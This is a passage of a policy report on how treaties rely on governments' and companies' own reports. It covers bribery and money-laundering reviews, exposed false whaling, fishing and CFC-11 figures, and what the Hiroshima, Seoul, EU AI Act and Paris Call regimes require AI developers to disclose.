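The people surveyed run the process and may overrate it. The survey left out ministers, companies and journalists. The answers are more persuasive where participants admit the limits of their own work, since they have little reason to play down their influence.

### Fewer countries that prosecute

Every member has passed a law against foreign bribery, but far fewer enforce it. By 2020, 21 of the then 44 members had never concluded a case. Transparency International, a campaign group, regularly rates how actively countries enforce the convention, and the number of countries in its top category has fallen.

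| Year of report | Countries rated as active enforcers |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| 2020 | Israel, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| 2022 | Switzerland, United States |

Repeated review did not prevent the decline. The reviews continued throughout this period, and Phase 4 was supposed to focus on enforcement. The ratings depend partly on when large cases finish, which can move a small country up or down a category.

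The United States has mattered more than any other member, because it also prosecutes foreign companies. In 231 of the 658 cases in the worldwide study that emerged outside the company's home country, American authorities acted first even though neither the company nor the official was American. A French or Japanese firm might therefore have feared the American Justice Department more than its own prosecutors, and that fear may explain some of the improvement after 2010.

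On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening foreign bribery cases for 180 days, arguing that enforcement made American companies less competitive. In new guidelines that June, the department told prosecutors to give priority to bribery that involves drug cartels, harms identifiable American companies or threatens national security, and to leave routine business practices alone. The convention forbids members to let national economic interests influence these decisions, and considering whether an American company lost business seems to conflict with that rule.

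The leakage research gives the American complaint some support, because companies outside the convention do seem to gain when others stop bribing. But Crippa and colleagues conclude from it that more countries should join and all members should enforce the rules, since an American retreat would recreate the situation that led to the convention. Crippa's earlier study also suggests that the law helps companies in moderately corrupt markets by giving them an excuse to refuse.

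The working group can criticise the United States in a published report that American delegates cannot veto, and it can order a repeat evaluation, but it cannot make American prosecutors open a case. Other members can partly make up for this by prosecuting more cases themselves, and in March 2025 prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint taskforce on international bribery. Companies also have to consider that a later American government could prosecute bribes paid now if the time limit has not run out.

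### Aid reviews and money-laundering lists

The OECD's reviews of development aid are gentler. Roughly every five years, officials from two donor countries examine a third, visit its capital and usually a country that receives its aid, and publish recommendations. A donor that ignores them faces few consequences beyond another review some years later. When Britain's 2020 review came out, the country was meeting the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. That November the government announced a cut to 0.5 percent to save money. Aid reviews may well improve how ministries run their programmes, but they put little pressure on a finance minister looking for savings.

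The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, shares the OECD's headquarters but is a separate body. Its reviews, like the OECD's, begin with a government's own account and a visit by officials from other countries. After a bad result, however, the FATF may put the country on its public "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses, or its "black list" of those it considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran. Banks read these lists and may ask customers in a listed country for more documents, charge them more or drop them.

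The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime, and argued that pressure from banks and investors was the reason. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Some of this very large effect may reflect problems that investors had noticed before the FATF acted.

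Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Robert Kudrle concluded in 2009 that blacklisting had no consistent effect on the money flowing through tax havens, and a 2017 study of offshore banking by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general penalty for being listed. These results may be compatible with the others, because investors who want secrecy have no reason to avoid a country with lax rules. Listing should do the most harm to an ordinary economy that needs loans from cautious foreign banks.

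A new law also doesn't guarantee that companies obey it. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. FATF standards require such firms to establish who their customers are. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and firms in rich OECD countries were laxer than those in tax havens. FATF reviewers now rate both a country's laws and how well its system works in practice. The bribery group made a similar change when it moved on to Phase 3.

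An advantage of the grey list over most treaty penalties is that a government can see exactly how to end the punishment. It agrees an action plan, carries it out, receives a visit and comes off the list, as Turkey did in 2024 and South Africa in 2025. Greece regained its emissions trading rights in a similar way. But listing also harms people who have done nothing wrong, such as migrants whose families can no longer receive money through a bank.

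Powerful countries are also less likely to be listed. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list. Even if it had, few banks could have afforded to avoid American customers.

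## How false reports have been found out

The International Whaling Commission, the UN's food agency and the secretariat of the Montreal Protocol all received false figures for years. None of them had inspectors like the OPCW's, so others had to find the errors. Biologists who had worked on whaling ships exposed the false whale catch figures, a statistical model cast doubt on China's reported fish catches, and air samples revealed production of a banned gas.

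### Two sets of whaling records

A 1946 convention required whaling countries to report the species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed. The Soviet Union signed it, but from 1948 Soviet fleets secretly ignored its limits. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, compared the official reports with industry records that stayed secret until after the Cold War. They estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, a third.

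| Soviet catch | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic blue whales | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Antarctic fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, all oceans | 355,393 | 534,119 |

The overall gap between the Soviet Union's actual and reported catches understates the deception, because it also reported whales it had not killed, including 8,000 fin whales. Among the species it under-reported, it left out about 190,000 whales.

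Moscow set the fleets high production targets, and crews that met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary. A good year's output often became the next year's target, so crews had to kill more whales to earn another bonus.

The false reports also led the commission to make a harmful decision. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The commission thought whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take females, whose numbers were already badly depleted.

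Long before the truth came out, outsiders had clues that the Soviet Union's whaling reports were false. Scientists at the time fired numbered steel tags into whales to track their movements. In 1962 the Soviet Union returned two tags that it said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but the International Whaling Commission's records showed that both had been fired into humpbacks. Clapham and Ivashchenko write in *A Whale of a Deception* that some people assumed these were copying errors. In 1965 the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than the reported catches could explain. He cited the tags as evidence of illegal whaling, but nobody at the commission followed it up.

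Three independent scientists whom the commission had asked to assess whale stocks also noticed that the Soviet figures made no sense, and left most of them out of their analysis. Norwegian whalers suspected cheating too, but kept quiet at the commission's meetings because they feared the Soviet Union would leave. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, because each country reported only its own.

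Norway first proposed international observers in 1954, but they did not start work until 1972. The Soviet Union at one point insisted that its ships would accept observers only from communist countries, and later refused to proceed until other governments had renegotiated its share of the catch. It had good reason to stall, since according to a secret report from the early 1960s, 60 percent of its Antarctic catch broke the rules and observers would put an end to those catches.

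Large-scale illegal whaling stopped when the observers arrived, which is some evidence that they worked, although whales had also become scarce. But Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships, and some illegal catches continued with the knowledge of Japanese observers while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

The Soviet Union's false whaling reports came to light through a chance conversation in 1992. A South African biologist could not find enough data on right whale foetuses, and Alexey Yablokov, a Russian biologist, offered records of several hundred. This was surprising because governments had protected the species since 1935. In December 1993 Yablokov, by then an adviser to President Yeltsin, told a conference in Texas about the illegal whaling. Other biologists who had sailed with the fleets found the true records, which the ships had kept in a second, secret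 log.

These biologists had known the truth for decades. One of them, Yuri Mikhalev, joined a fleet in 1964 and complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months. By the time Mikhalev and his colleagues could speak freely, the Soviet Union no longer existed and the commission had banned commercial whaling, so the exposure corrected the scientific record but came too late to save any whales.

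### A catch too large for the sea

China's reported sea catch grew rapidly from the mid-1980s. China sent the figures to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which compiles the world's fishing statistics but cannot verify what governments send, as The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures* explained. The reports were not meant to show compliance with a catch limit, and the incentive to falsify them came from inside the country. Local officials advanced their careers by reporting growth, so they had reason to overstate catches, whereas the Soviet incentive was to understate them.

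*The Marine Fisheries of China* (Watson, Pang and Pauly, 2001) divides the sea into a grid and predicts the catch in each cell from features such as depth and plankton growth. According to Newsweek (2002), the predictions were accurate in most of the world but much lower than the official figures in China. If those figures were right, China's coastal waters were nearly as productive as Peru's, which are among the richest fishing grounds on Earth.

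Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly published a fuller version in *Nature* in November 2001. Their model predicted a Chinese catch of about 5.5 million tonnes for 1999, against an official figure of 10.1 million. Official statistics showed the world's catch growing by about 330,000 tonnes a year since 1988, but with the Chinese figures corrected, it had been shrinking by about 360,000 tonnes a year. Governments and investors had therefore spent more than a decade believing the oceans could support more fishing.

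In the late 1990s, China's central government announced a "zero growth" policy for the fish catch, partly to stop local officials from exaggerating their numbers. The policy removed the reward for reporting an increase, but it also gave officials a new target, so flat reported catches after that date aren't much more trustworthy than rising ones.

The size of the error is still uncertain. In Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, the head of the FAO's fisheries data unit spoke of "alleged discrepancies", though he was in China at the time helping to improve the statistics. In 2008 China cut its production figures for 2006 by more than 10 percent after a national farm census. The cut supports the charge of over-reporting, but it included farmed fish and was proportionally much smaller than the gap Watson and Pauly found.

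Part of that gap may also reflect real catches. In 2017 Cody Szuwalski and colleagues showed that an ecosystem model could roughly reproduce the high catches reported for the East China Sea. In their model, heavy fishing removes the large predators, which leaves more small fish for people to catch. These catches could look exaggerated when compared with predictions based on how lightly fished waters behave.

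China is suspected of the opposite error, under-reporting, for its ships in distant waters. *China's distant‐water fisheries in the 21st century*, by Pauly, Belhabib and colleagues, estimated that these ships caught about 4.6 million tonnes a year between 2000 and 2011, while China reported about 368,000 tonnes a year to the FAO. The estimate is rough, ranging from 3.4 to 6.1 million tonnes, but even the low end is about nine times the reported figure.

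### A banned gas in the air

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned production of the gas from 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but emissions should have fallen as the remaining stock shrank.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

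Changes in air circulation could have produced some of the pattern, and Montzka and colleagues thought the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But two other signs pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which their simulations could reproduce only with extra emissions in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia.

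Soon after the study appeared in May 2018, campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental group, went to China and found foam manufacturers using CFC-11 illegally. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source by using weather models to trace polluted air measured at stations in South Korea and Japan back to its origin. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough.

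The table gives later estimates from a factsheet by the American government's atmospheric agency, NOAA (2021), in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2012 | 56 | 7 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. They credit tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. Chinese authorities reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of factories, according to the science news service idw. Production in eastern China seems to have begun falling in 2017 or 2018, so part of the decline may have started before anyone published the discovery. Even so, emissions returned to their old level within about a year of the first study, which is fast for an environmental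 treaty.

Most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam, which will leak it for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that factories secretly made an average of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, but the extra emissions from 2014 to 2018 averaged only 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year.

### Insiders, anomalies and measurements

| | Soviet whaling | Chinese fish catches | CFC-11 |
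|---|---|---|---|
| False reports began | 1948 | Mid-1980s | About 2013 |
| Public exposure | 1993 | 2001 | 2018 |
| Delay | 45 years | About 15 years | About 5 years |
| Main source of exposure | Insiders and their records | A statistical anomaly | Physical measurement |
| What followed | Corrected records, after the whaling had ended | Revised statistics and a continuing dispute | A crackdown and a rapid fall in emissions |

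Insiders supplied by far the most detail. Ships' logs made it possible to correct the Soviet record species by species, which no outside calculation could have done. But insiders can usually speak only once it is safe, which may not be until the government falls. Outsiders knew for a decade that Syria's declaration was wrong, but most of the documents and witnesses became available only after Assad fell.

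Statistical anomalies can appear early and take little effort to find, since the evidence is often in the reports themselves. But people can explain them away. Chittleborough's calculation was correct and public in 1965, and it changed nothing. Somebody must have both the duty to pursue an anomaly and the power to demand an explanation, and nobody at the whaling commission had both.

Physical measurement doesn't depend on the violator's cooperation, and it is harder to dismiss as a clerical error. It works when the violation leaves a trace that outsiders can measure, such as a gas in the open air. Aircraft surveys also found methane leaks missing from the American inventory this way. But measurement can miss small violations. With a margin of error of 5,000 tonnes either way, scientists would have struggled to tell a 6,000-tonne increase in CFC-11 from no increase. Measurement also could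 only trace the emissions to a province or two, and investigators had to visit factories to learn who was using the gas.

The delays in the table suggest that measurement exposes false reports faster, but three cases can't establish this, and other differences between them could also explain the delays. The Soviet Union was a closed state that could silence its biologists, while scientists had been measuring CFC-11 since the 1970s, before the cheating began.

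All such comparisons also rest on a biased sample, because researchers can study only the false reports that have been discovered. Suppose governments file 100 false reports, 20 about gases that instruments can detect and 80 about activities inside closed buildings. Instruments expose 10 of the 20, and insiders expose 4 of the 80. Researchers who studied the 14 known cases would conclude that measurement exposes most false reports, when it exposed only one in ten and 86 remain hidden. The average time to discovery is misleading for the same reason, since it leaves out any secret that has been kept for 60 years and is still undiscovered.

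### Error or deceit

A false figure may be a lie or an honest mistake, and checkers often can't tell which from the number alone. An official who checked China's catch figures told Newsweek that his office would call local agencies to ask whether the numbers were real, "but we have no proof." Some of the people who supplied the figures were guessing and others were exaggerating, and the national total included both kinds of error.

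The CFC-11 case is ambiguous in a different way, because the Chinese government may not have known that its report was wrong. It reported no production for the banned uses, but illegal factories have reason to hide from their own government. When Chinese inspectors searched for the gas, they found much less than atmospheric measurements implied. The factories may have closed or moved before the inspectors arrived, or the inspectors may not have looked very hard, and air samples cannot show which explanation is right.

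Patterns in the reported data can help expose false reports. In 1964 the whaling commission's scientists pointed out that suspiciously many whales, especially sperm whales, had reported lengths at or just above the legal minimum. Careless measurement would also have produced some lengths just below it. The scientists had detected a practice of falsifying lengths that both Japanese and Soviet whalers followed.

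Errors that consistently favour the reporting country look more suspicious than errors that go both ways, but this test can fail. The Soviet Union reported 18 percent more fin whales than it killed, which anyone who checked only those figures might have put down to sloppy bookkeeping. The fleets had recorded the true numbers in secret logs all along, which ruled out that explanation.

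## What AI safety commitments require to be disclosed, and what has been

Most international commitments on AI safety are promises companies make about their own conduct, and usually nobody is responsible for checking what they disclose. One AI treaty requires governments to report, but no government has had to file a report yet. European Union law is stricter because it requires developers to send documents to a regulator that can fine them.

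| Instrument | Who discloses | What | To whom | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Governments that join | Steps taken to apply the treaty | A conference of the parties | None specified |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (2024 and 2025) | Developers that offer models in the EU | A safety framework, a report on each of the most powerful models, and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines, or an order to withdraw a model |
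| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Organisations that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire on managing risk | The public, on the OECD's website | Removal from a list |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | A safety framework with limits on risk | The public, with more detail for governments | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | Governments and companies that sign | Results of evaluations, and models' abilities and known risks | Partly the public, otherwise unspecified | None |

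### A duty on governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 24 requires each party to report on how it is applying the convention within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which decides their format. The convention does not create a committee of independent experts like the one that questions governments about torture.

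The reporting duty also misses much of what worries people about advanced AI. The convention mainly covers public authorities, and each party chooses how to deal with private companies. It exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use. A government could therefore report fully and truthfully without mentioning the largest training run in its territory.

The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. After Albania signed, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date of entry into force. Canada, Japan and Israel had signed but not ratified. No report can be due before late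 2028.

### A code with a law behind it

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published by the European Commission in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show separately that it meets the Act's other requirements.

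A developer that signs the safety chapter must send the AI Office its full safety framework and, normally, a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market. The developer has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and 15 days for one that seriously harms people's health. The public gets summaries at most.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to test it. A developer that conceals a risk from the AI Office therefore faces some chance of being discovered and heavily fined.

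### What companies promised

The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023, when the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire about how organisations apply the code. Its 39 questions cover subjects such as testing, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The OECD publishes the answers in full.

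The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge and to file again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not "assess or verify the substance" of the answers. The penalty the OECD may impose for filing false information, or for acting inconsistently with a report, is removal from its online list of organisations. Since staff don't look for such cases, a journalist, a rival or an employee would have to expose them.

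At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover more than reporting. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considers intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, according to the law firm Freshfields. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

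Companies set these thresholds themselves, much as governments choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement, and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Under the Seoul text, companies should be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments" (Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*), but they may withhold details they judge dangerous to disclose or commercially sensitive.

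### Paris and Bridgetown

Governments and companies signed a further declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal because insiders supplied the best evidence that Soviet whaling reports were false. The declaration sets no deadlines and does not specify who would decide whether a signer had kept its word.

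The first signers were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. By the next day, a list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

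Published versions of the Paris Call differ on whether they mention verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French president's version, calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification. The difference may only be left over from an earlier draft, and neither version explains how verification would work.

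Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His request does not oblige anyone to disclose anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the work (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)).

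The American government has favoured self-regulation. In September 2026 President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Who filed under the Hiroshima framework

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, according to a count of the OECD's public list on 19 November 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google. The other nine, including Amazon and the Japanese technology company SoftBank, did not.

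Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed a report under the HAIP framework. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports that Meta and Mistral had helped to develop it. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek cannot file, because the framework is open only to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or have adopted the OECD's AI principles.

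When the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, it published the names of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it (OECD (2026)). By 19 November, only about 20 of them had a new report listed. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that did not. Filing is voluntary and the OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may still arrive. However, it had asked for them by 1 September to include them in its next analysis.

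Several companies that did file again were late under the OECD's rule. OpenAI and Microsoft filed their first reports in April 2025, and the OECD dates their second ones to the third quarter of 2026, at least 14 months later. The OECD could have removed them from the list for a gap that long, but it was redesigning the questionnaire during this time, which partly excuses them.

The number of reports rose from 25 to 35, but we can infer little about the riskiest systems from that increase. The new version was meant to attract smaller organisations, and the 19 newcomers include the company that runs the Paris metro, an online marketplace for freelancers and several small consultancies. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only newcomer known for building large general-purpose models. Meta has a worse reporting record than a Korean preparatory school that has filed in both years.

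### What the reports contained

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available in late 2025, which ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one focused on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Some organisations marked several questions "not applicable", which is reasonable for a firm that uses AI but doesn't train it.

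Readers therefore found it hard to compare the reports, although comparison was one of the framework's main purposes. If one developer describes how it tested a new model for help with biological weapons, and another describes the committee that approves its testing policy, readers can't tell which tests more thoroughly. The 2026 version asks different questions of model developers, application developers and users, which should make the reports easier to compare.

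The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, found that developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that few organisations had adopted technical tools such as watermarks for AI-generated content. The second finding is easier to believe because it is unflattering. But both findings summarise what organisations wrote about themselves, so any false answers would have gone into the analysis too.

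Much of the reports' content was not new. Ema and colleagues interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file. Some said they had mainly reorganised public information, while others said they had to collect information from different departments. Reports that mainly reorganise public information save readers some searching but disclose almost nothing new.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

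Four more companies later accepted the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 of the 20 as having published a safety framework. The paper is by METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| When published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Mid-2024 | Naver, Magic |
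| Early 2025, around the Paris summit | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI (in draft) |
| Not among METR's twelve | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

The first three companies to publish frameworks did so before they signed the Seoul summit's commitments, so the summit can't explain those frameworks. But seven companies published theirs within weeks of the deadline, which probably influenced the timing or the decision to publish. Governments similarly hurried to submit climate targets around the summit in Brazil.

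The deadline had less effect on the other eight companies. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still counted "at least 12" companies with frameworks. Some of the eight may no longer build frontier models, but Mistral does build large ones. Because it signed the EU code, it must also give the AI Office a framework, which the public may never see in full.

xAI's draft shows why a count of documents can mislead. The company published it on the day the Paris summit opened, and it applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six. In the meantime it released Grok 4, then its most powerful model, without the usual safety report.

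### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined eight earlier commitments that sixteen companies made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent.

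Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores reflect what companies published about their security, not how good it was, so a company with excellent security could still score zero. Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about their defences. The study therefore doesn't show that companies broke this promise. It shows that outsiders can't tell whether most of them kept it, which is a serious problem.

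The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure, not safety. It scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal where their training data came from and how much computing power they used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

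The first increase is some of the better evidence that outside scoring can get companies to disclose information. Before the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports, and companies disclosed information they had never made public. Scores later fell, partly because the indicators became tougher and the group of companies changed, but Meta and Mistral, which appeared in both editions, also dropped sharply. A company that publishes more to raise its index score can publish less the following year without penalty.

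A third audit, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), relies on expert judgment. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risks. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and Mistral came last. By then Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code and had pledged to file a Hiroshima report, and it signed the Paris Call a few months later. Signatures are evidently a poor guide to how experts rate a company's safety. However, the experts rely heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company may get a worse grade than its conduct deserves.

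Reviewers for the index also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The companies' published policies were accurate when written. Disclosing them let outsiders notice the change but did not prevent it.

### Effects on training and release

No published case seems to show a company cancelling a training run or holding back a model because of a duty or promise to disclose. The closest examples concern safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its published framework required stricter protections in such a case. The commitment probably influenced how Anthropic released the model, since ignoring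 a public rule would have been embarrassing. But Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and judged the results, and it might have added the same protections under a private policy.

Other models were also released before their safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it had kept them. Critics may have helped get the document published sooner or in more detail. Because it was published after the release, the document could not have affected the decision to release the model.

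Disclosure may still have an effect despite this lack of evidence. A company that abandons a model because it would look bad in a safety report has little reason to announce it, so outsiders may never learn that the model existed. Employees might know of such cases, and researchers could interview them about close decisions. Under the EU code, the AI Office will also have a record of which models changed after developers submitted their reports, which it could choose to publish.

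### Shared habits or false assurance

Defenders of voluntary reporting mostly point to its effects inside companies. Many of the people whom Ema and colleagues interviewed said that answering the questionnaire had made departments talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* also lists internal benefits as evidence of the scheme's value. Governments report the same kind of benefit from compiling climate inventories. The benefit is plausible, especially for a firm that had never written down who may stop a product launch, but it is probably smallest at the largest developers, which already had safety teams and published policies.

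They also argue that a voluntary scheme creates a common format that a stricter one can later use. The ozone treaties, which began without required cuts, are an encouraging precedent. One revision has already made the Hiroshima framework's questions more specific. But the governments in the ozone treaties met repeatedly to tighten their own obligations, whereas companies that dislike a stricter questionnaire can stop filing.

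The favourable evidence from human rights and bribery treaties offers limited support for self-reporting on AI safety, because those regimes review each member repeatedly. Under the Hiroshima framework, organisations file their answers, the OECD posts them, and a general analysis follows, but nobody has yet reviewed any organisation individually.

Ranking the reports would be an easy way to scrutinise them, but some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking in June 2025. The OECD records the argument that ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation". This argument has some merit, because a developer that admits to a near miss might rank below one that hides it. But a ranking could give credit for admissions, as Creamer and Simmons did when they scored governments' torture reports. Without any comparison, a company gains nothing from writing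 a candid report instead of a bland one.

Critics think unchecked disclosure can be worse than none, because it makes people believe that somebody is in control. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. Companies that file a Hiroshima report can have their logo displayed under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. The OECD states that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but a hospital manager choosing between two AI products may see only the logo and the OECD's name. Bogen and colleagues, who broadly favour the framework, also think public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure good risk management, and want stronger verification.

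These reports have probably given the general public little false assurance so far, because few people have heard of them. Even among people who work on AI, only about half were familiar with the Hiroshima framework, and not in any depth, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university. The risk is greater with legislators. Some companies told Ema and colleagues that they filed partly to show governments that they were responsible and to influence future regulation. A minister deciding whether to legislate could easily take a long list of reports as a sign that no law is needed.

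## Writing an AI reporting duty that others can check

Anyone drafting an AI reporting duty has to decide who reports, what they report, who else can observe the same facts, who examines the report, what happens after a bad one, and how often to repeat the process. Older treaties offer a precedent for each decision. The hardest is what to report, because many proposals rely on the amount of computing used to train a model, and that has become a poor guide to which models matter.

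### States, companies or both

Governments join treaties and can compel companies to answer questions, but they often don't know what those companies have trained. If a country lets its one large AI developer report directly to an international body, people who understand the subject will write the reports, but the developer can stop reporting, as nine organisations did after their first Hiroshima report. If a ministry reports instead, the duty binds the state, but the ministry may protect the developer and will probably leave out the army's own AI projects.

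Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies give figures to their government, which declares them to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors can then visit the plants. An AI treaty could go further and have each developer send the same file to its national regulator and to an international secretariat, while the government separately lists its large data centres and chip imports. If a developer reports 50,000 chips and customs records show that it received 90,000, someone has to explain the difference. Filing twice costs more and adds another place where company information could leak, but it gives examiners two accounts from people with different interests.

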